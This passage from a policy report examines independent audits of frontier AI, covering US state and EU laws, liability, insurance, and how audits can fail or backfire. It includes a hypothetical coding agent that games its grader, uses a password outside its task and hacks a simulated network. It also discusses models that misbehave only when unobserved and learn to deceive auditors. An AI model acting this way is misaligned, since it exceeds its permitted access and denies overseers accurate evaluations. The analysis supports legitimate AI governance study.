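The Act does not require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The publicity of a court case would probably hurt it more than the fine. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The Act discourages this only mildly, by making the company publish a justification for any material change to its framework.

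Illinois officials cannot stop a release because of a bad audit. From 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is only a little like a licence, because the statement covers matters such as addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

The Act's whistleblower protections bar a company from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, their own managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate, but they do not cover reports to an outside auditor. An employee in the position of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed would have to rely on other laws or take the concern to the state instead.

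California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require developers to use them. Under *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), a state agency will set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to join a state register of AI auditors before they sell an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must tell the company about any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, which would help later readers judge a report that found no problems. But the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the audited company, and the law penalizes only auditors who break its rules.

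The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and parts of the European Union's AI Act with laws that generally make developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, but the European law has much stronger sanctions. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, which for a company with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest single fine in Illinois. However, developers of general-purpose models do not need the Commission's approval before a release. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to have outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions.

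| Law | Who it covers | Outside audit it requires | Who receives the report | What can follow a bad finding | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Yearly governance audit, limited to compliance | The company; redacted copies go to the public, the attorney general and a state agency | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the company broke the Act or its own framework | Audits from January 2028 |
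| California SB 813 | Auditors who want official designation | None | No rule for audit reports; designated auditors report yearly on their methods to the state | A court may consider the audit as evidence | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling audits of controls needed for compliance with state law | None | The audited company | Nothing under this law, unless the auditor broke the rules | January 2029 |
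| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with thresholds close to those in Illinois | None | Not applicable | Not applicable; the Act's fines match those in Illinois | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | None routinely; the Commission can order a system evaluation | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
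| EU code of practice | Companies that sign its safety chapter | System evaluations, with exceptions | The Commission's AI Office | The company may find it harder to show that it complies with the Act | Since August 2025 |

### What stays voluntary

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside audits, but its auditor checks what the company has done against the Act and the company's own framework. For most of Apollo's five types, that is a long way from the audit Sharkey and colleagues had in mind:

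| Type of audit | What the Illinois auditor would check | What the company may still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| System evaluations | Whether the company ran the tests it promised | Letting outsiders test the model |
| Training design audits | Very little, since training plans are not among the ten topics a framework must cover | Any outside review before a run |
| Deployment audits | Whether the company reviewed its risk assessments and safeguards when it decided to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | An outside opinion on the plan before the release |
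| Security audits | Whether the company followed its stated practices for protecting unreleased weights | A team of outsiders trying to steal them |
| Governance audits | Compliance, internal controls and the powers of senior staff | An outside judgement on whether the framework is good enough |

A company's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a report published with each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could presumably comply by reporting almost no outside involvement. Readers would still learn this when the model came out, whereas the yearly audit might come many months later.

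### Courts and insurers

People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under the Illinois Act, but the Act leaves their rights under other laws intact. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. An audit report could help either side. If the auditor had warned of a flaw in a safeguard and an attacker later exploited that flaw, the victim could argue that the developer knew of the danger and did nothing. If the auditor had found the safeguard sound, the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

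California's legislators changed their minds several times about how much an audit should count in a lawsuit. In an early draft of SB 813, certification was a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. A later draft presumed that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the law as passed, an audit done to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This seems the best of the three, because a complete defence would have made a lenient auditor extremely valuable to its client and left courts unable to correct the auditor's mistakes.

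A liability shield can also discourage audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, proposed to protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. Under such a rule, a developer that ignored an audit's warning might be liable, while one that never commissioned an audit might be found merely careless and keep its protection.

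Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster causes harm H, the company's assets are W and the victims have a probability q of winning, the company's expected payment is q × min(H, W). For example, if the harm is $1 trillion, the company is worth $100 billion and the victims have an even chance of winning, the expected payment is $50 billion, a twentieth of the harm. A court case can also take years, and some disasters could leave no working court to hear it.

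Insurers could act earlier by refusing cover until an auditor has examined the company. The auditor's opinion would then affect the premium, which managers notice every year. But an insurer that has agreed to pay at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion. Insurers also have no past catastrophe of this kind from which to calculate a premium, so they would depend heavily on the auditor's judgement.

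### Approval before release, or promises enforced afterwards

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends flexible commitments like the accord. It argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against a company that breaks a public promise. It also argues that companies can choose specialist auditors without waiting for the government to license them, and that if something goes wrong despite the audits, the public and the courts can tell whether the company was negligent or had an accident that existing best practice would not have prevented.

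Others want every major release to pass an independent audit against an external standard, with a regulator able to refuse permission. They argue that a company may see that its system is becoming more dangerous and still feel unable to wait while its rivals go ahead. Sharkey and colleagues would also require this kind of approval for large training runs.

Flexible commitments can start sooner than laws. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while SB 315's audits begin almost 18 months after Illinois's governor signed it, according to the dates in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Once both systems are running, though, the FTC can act only after a company has broken a promise, and a court can usually act only after somebody has been hurt. A regulator that approves releases can act before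 either happens, but it also delays safe products. If a developer makes a major release every 110 days and each review takes 60 days, it will have a finished model waiting for approval more than half the time, unless the auditors start work before training ends.

Competition between companies favours binding rules, since a company that delays a release because of an audit loses less if the same law binds its rivals. Cato concedes that a new developer that never signed the accord could ignore it, and that courts might take a long time to establish its terms as a standard for everyone. Laws also have gaps. Illinois would not require an audit of a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model while its revenue was below $500 million. Foreign developers could also be outside the regulator's reach.

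Companies could try to capture either system. Under the accord, the companies develop the standards for their own controls, and Cato notes that smaller firms have no say in them. Companies would also have reason to lobby a regulator with power over releases, and large ones can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information. Regulated companies therefore help to write binding rules as well as voluntary ones, though this need not be capture, because a developer may know better than a legislator how an audit could leak secrets.

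The regulator might also misuse its power. Cato worries that the accord sets no limits on how the government may punish a company, and cites export controls on Anthropic's models as a possible way to ban a product in practice. An official with a grudge could do more harm with a formal power to stop releases, unless the law stated clear grounds for using it and let the company appeal. With those protections, such a law could be safer for companies than the undefined powers Cato describes.

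The hardest objection to mandatory approval is that the expertise it requires may not exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build, and finds little agreement on the key risks. METR's inconclusive test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have given a regulator little basis for a decision. Flexible commitments have the same problem, because the FTC would have to decide whether a company's controls had been "robust", and a judge would have to decide, perhaps years later, whether they had been reasonable.

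The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Under mandatory approval the company waits, and under flexible commitments it releases the model. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 major releases are dangerous, and that auditors catch 80% of these but wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones. They would stop 16 dangerous releases and 98 safe ones. If each wrongful delay cost $200 million, preventing each dangerous release would cost about $1.2 billion. That is too much if the typical dangerous release does $100 million of damage, but well worth paying if it kills thousands of people. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who consider a catastrophe plausible will tend to accept far more unnecessary delay than people who don't.

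The case for letting a regulator block a release is strongest when the developer cannot undo it, above all when it publishes a model's weights. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, a regulator could allow a small release and order a withdrawal if monitoring revealed a problem, which would be much less disruptive than making every customer wait. Neither power would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal evaluation. To prevent an incident like that, a regulator would need authority over training and internal use, which none of the American laws described here provides.

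## How the audits combine, and how they can increase risk

An AI system can pass one type of audit and fail another, because each type examines a different part of the chain of causes. Suppose a company plans to build a coding agent called Kestrel, which turns out to be very good at hacking, and a separate team carries out each of the five audits.

### One system through five audits

The training design auditors start when there is only a plan for training Kestrel. Kestrel will learn by repairing faulty software, and in one group of tasks the grader would give it full marks for making a server send the right reply, even if it broke into the server to do so. The company rewrites the grader. Later tests might have revealed a habit of breaking into servers, but the company would then have had to train the habit out. The auditors cannot tell from the plan how good at hacking Kestrel will become.

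The evaluators measure that after training. With its refusals switched off, Kestrel takes over a simulated company network in four of ten attempts. In another test, it gets stuck and uses a password it found outside its assigned task. Nobody could have learned either fact from the training plan. But the evaluators test Kestrel with the company's standard instructions, and they don't know who its users will be.

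The deployment auditors compare these results with the release plan. The company wants to sell the public a version that refuses hacking requests and sell security firms one that accepts them. The auditors find that anyone with a business email address could register as a security firm. Customers could also add documents to Kestrel's instructions, so the auditors ask the evaluators to repeat the network test with a manual for attack software added. Kestrel now succeeds in seven out of ten attempts.

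The company tightens both rules, but the security auditors then find a forgotten copy of Kestrel's weights on a research server that 200 people can read. Anyone who stole that copy could use the model without registering.

The governance auditors find out why these problems lasted. An engineer had twice reported the forgotten copy to a manager who had no authority to delete it. The board had read that Kestrel's hacking ability was "limited", and the executive who approves releases gets a bonus for launching on time. If the company had just deleted the copy and changed the registration rules, its next system would probably have had similar problems. But governance auditors who saw only the board's papers would have believed Kestrel was harmless.

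This works only if the teams share their results. The security auditors need the evaluators' scores to judge how much protection Kestrel needs, and the governance auditors need them to see that the board's summary was wrong. If each team reports only to the company, nobody outside it can make these comparisons.

### When several audits miss the same fault

More than one team could have discovered that Kestrel used passwords outside its task. The evaluators might have seen it in a test, the security auditors in the logs of Kestrel's work inside the company, and the governance auditors in an interview with an engineer. Apollo Research calls this overlap "defence in depth".

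Suppose each of these three audits has a 37% chance of missing the fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.37³, or about 5%.

The errors may not be independent, because all three teams depend on the company for information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company misleads all of them, for instance by leaving the misbehaving version of Kestrel off its list of models, in which case every team misses the fault. Otherwise, each team misses it 30% of the time, independently of the others. Each audit's miss rate is still 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%, but the chance that all three miss the fault is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30³, or about 12%.

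More audits of the same kind would barely help:

| Number of audits | All miss it, if errors are independent | All miss it, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10.0% |

When there is a 10% chance that all the teams are misled, the chance that every audit misses the fault can't fall below 10%, however many audits there are. If one team had a source that the company did not control, such as computing records from a data centre's owner, the chance that all three teams are misled might fall to 2%. The three audits would then all miss the fault less than 5% of the time, which is better than ten audits that share the weakness.

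*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how the nuclear industry requires its layers of protection to be independent and to differ in design, so that one "common cause" cannot defeat several at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for common causes among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions under which they would fail. They did not study audits, which they considered a different kind of protection that could usefully be added.

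AI tools could become another shared cause, since auditors increasingly need them to read a company's records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The study awaits peer review and concerns programming, but it suggests that two auditors who read the same logs with different companies' models may still overlook the same things. Having people read a random sample of the logs would be a useful check.

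### False confidence

An audit that catches most dangerous systems can still increase risk if people take greater risks with the systems that pass. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the auditors catch 70% of dangerous systems and the company withholds those, the chance that it releases a dangerous system falls to 3%.

Without an audit, the company would have been cautious and sold the system to 1,000 customers. If expected harm is proportional to the number of customers, it would have been 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units. After a pass, the company is confident enough to sell to 4,000, and expected harm is 0.03 × 4,000 = 120 units. The audit has increased expected harm, even though the auditors did what they said they would.

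In general, if auditors catch a share c of dangerous systems, expected harm rises when passing the audit multiplies exposure by more than 1/(1 − c). This limit is about 3.3 times for c = 0.7 and 10 times for c = 0.9. The original 10% chance of danger cancels out, so the limit is the same however likely the system is to be dangerous.

The calculation leaves out the benefits of wider use and assumes that withheld systems do no harm, that the auditors never reject a safe system, and that the audit is the only reason exposure increases. If thieves steal a withheld system or it does damage inside the company, the limit is lower than 3.3. Harm may also not be proportional to exposure. If the main danger is that one terrorist gets help with a weapon, and a thousand terrorists already have access, quadrupling the number of customers adds little risk. But if the company responds to a pass by connecting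 the system to power stations, harm could rise much faster than the number of customers.

Supporters of auditing want some of this extra exposure. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would lead to broader adoption of AI, including in high-stakes work, and Apollo Research expects them to attract investment. This is a benefit if the added confidence matches the added safety. In the example, a system that has passed still has about a 3% chance of being dangerous, so someone who treats that chance as zero will take too much risk.

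Nobody appears to have measured how much more widely AI companies release systems after a good audit. If a company would have sold its system to everyone anyway, the audit does not increase exposure, and false confidence does little harm. False confidence is most dangerous when a decision depends on the audit, for example when a government agency refuses to use any system that has not passed. Auditors can limit this danger by stating what a pass covers, such as use by 1,000 vetted customers without access to industrial equipment, and by requiring a new review before the company allows any wider use.

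That may not be enough, because readers often think an audit shows more than the auditor claims. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

### Other ways an audit can backfire

Some companies may encourage this misunderstanding through safety-washing, which means using an audit to make a dangerous product look responsible. A developer might, for example, commission a narrow test of its chatbot and cite the result when people ask about its unreleased models. Apollo Research thinks that careful communication, better evaluations and licences for auditors can keep this risk small. These measures would help against careless auditors, but they do less when an honest auditor writes a careful report and the company quotes only the most favourable sentence.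 For such cases, auditors need a contractual right to publicly correct misleading statements about their work.

Having an auditor can also make a company's own staff less careful. Suppose the company's tests catch 80% of serious faults and auditors catch half of the rest, so 10% get through. If the staff relax because they know someone will check their work, and their tests catch only 50%, then 25% get through, which is more than the 20% that would get through without an auditor. Apollo Research also worries that a developer could use its auditor as a legal shield after an accident. A good response is to keep the developer legally responsible whatever the auditor concludes, and to have auditors record how many faults the company had already found. If that number falls from one audit to the next, the company may have started leaving the work to the auditors. It is mildly reassuring that, as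 noted earlier, employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

Training to the test is harder to prevent. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a model, of which 58 behave well, 40 misbehave openly and two misbehave only when they believe nobody is testing them. The auditors' test catches all 40 that misbehave openly. If the developer discards them, two of the remaining 60 versions are dangerous, or about 3%. If it instead trains the 40 until they pass, and 30 improve while ten only learn to hide their misbehaviour, then 12 of the 100 versions that pass are dangerous, or 12%.

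These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters what a developer does after a failed test. Discarding the versions that fail is much safer than training on the test, but every dangerous version that remains can deceive the auditors. Developers who repeat this over many generations of models may end up selecting for the versions that deceive best. Apollo Research hopes that a large and varied set of tests will reduce this problem, but accepts that it can never disappear entirely. Keeping tests secret does not help against a model that recognises tests in general.

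Auditors can also leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020. Perhaps few of those third parties were auditors, and a security audit may fix more vulnerabilities than it creates. But an auditor's list of a developer's weaknesses would be very useful to someone trying to steal from the developer, so auditors' computers also need strong protection.

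A more radical objection applies to almost any safety measure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands lets her climb higher, so she falls further. They argue that if AI is certain to cause a disaster eventually (an event that kills at least 10,000 people), a measure that only postpones the disaster until AI is more powerful makes it worse. They present the argument as a puzzle whose premises the reader must accept or reject.

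The premise that disaster is certain may be wrong, since safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will, because safety measures depend on fallible people and machines, and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Other responses are to try to limit the damage, or to argue that what people learn before the first disaster outweighs the added harm when it comes.

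Whether an audit reduces catastrophic risk depends largely on whether the auditor can delay the development of more capable systems. An auditor who only finds faults for a company to repair may help it go on to build more dangerous systems. If the auditor's findings can hold back the next training run, people have time to understand the current system before a more powerful one is built. History gives some support to the objection that preventing smaller failures can delay regulation, because governments have often acted only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began to require approval of new medicines after one killed more than 100 people in 1937. But people can also learn from accidents that kill nobody, as when the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some of its training and strengthen its monitoring.

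### What auditing in general is supposed to achieve

Supporters also expect auditing to have effects beyond finding faults. The first is to delay dangerous systems, which gives safety researchers more time. There is little evidence for this effect yet. The delays of 2026 show that companies can slow down, but the companies chose those delays themselves, often after an accident, and no published audit appears to have caused any of the delays.

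The evidence that auditing strengthens safety norms is somewhat better. Anthropic corrected its claims about training pressure after METR questioned them. The factories in the Gujarat trial also cut their pollution, but a regulator could penalize them. It is unknown whether a voluntary audit changes how an AI company behaves when it is not being audited.

Auditors who work with several companies could also spread good practice between them, and METR has had the opportunity. Its *Featured Research* lists an exercise in March 2026 in which it attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, followed by the review of internal AI use at four companies and the investigation at OpenAI. For the four-company review, METR gave each company a private report on its own weaknesses. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and says it sometimes left out an unflattering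 claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. The public record contains good examples of a company fixing a fault that outsiders found in its own system, but much less evidence of a company making a repair because an auditor had seen the same problem at another company.

Auditing might also reduce racing, in which companies take risks because they fear a rival will get ahead. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company may feel less pressure to release an untested model if published reviews show that its competitors are being careful too. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly economic models and one idealised experiment.

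*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and would all be ruined by the same catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each company uses to make AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

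Gan then considers the White House accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Its audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work, but even if every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. The 75% comes from a published scenario rather than from data, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. An audit that only checks safeguards does not change what a company gains by arriving first, and this reasoning is more robust than the numbers.

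An audit that reveals how capable a company's unreleased systems are might do more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two companies that can each slow down or speed up in response to the other. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build a larger lead before the other reacts. An outsider who promptly reported both companies' internal progress would let each company react sooner.

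In the same model, however, companies restrain themselves only if they have enough to fear from a disaster, and they always race when the danger is low. Two companies might therefore go faster if reassuring audits led them to believe that the danger had fallen. This is another case of false confidence, in which the companies themselves are misled.

Telling companies about each other's progress could backfire too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. An auditor might therefore encourage caution by showing that a rival is behaving safely, but provoke recklessness by revealing that the rival is far ahead. The participants were playing a simple game, so the result is only weak evidence of how executives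 would behave.

### Routes to catastrophe that audits cover poorly

All of these effects depend on wide participation. If two of ten companies with similar systems refuse to be audited, even the best audits of the other eight don't directly reduce the danger from those two. The two also save the cost of the audits, which may help them gain customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that partial participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage while leaving the public exposed to the least careful ones. A secret government project would be even harder to audit, because no customer, insurer or court could press it to admit an auditor.

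Audits also work best while only a few organisations can build dangerous systems. Apollo Research lists this as one of its assumptions, and says that auditing would become much harder, though not impossible, if everyone could train a powerful system or easily modify one. Publishing a model's weights makes it easy to modify, and if someone fine-tunes it for hacking a year after its audit, no auditor checks the new version. Brundage and colleagues designed their proposals for models whose weights stay private, and say that only some of the proposals apply to models with published weights.

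The definition of frontier AI creates another gap. If progress continues, a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability could fall more than a year behind the best models, and so outside the definition, but still be able to break into a company's network. Defenders may have improved by then, but not all will have. Audit rules therefore need a fixed threshold for dangerous capability as well as one that moves with the frontier.

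Some disasters might not begin with a fault at any one developer. Brundage and colleagues leave out what they call structural risks, such as people gradually losing skills they have handed over to AI, or an economy so dependent on AI that a power cut would do far more damage than today. Every developer could do well in all five audits while such a dependence grew, because it would result from the decisions of millions of users rather than from anything an auditor could find inside one company.
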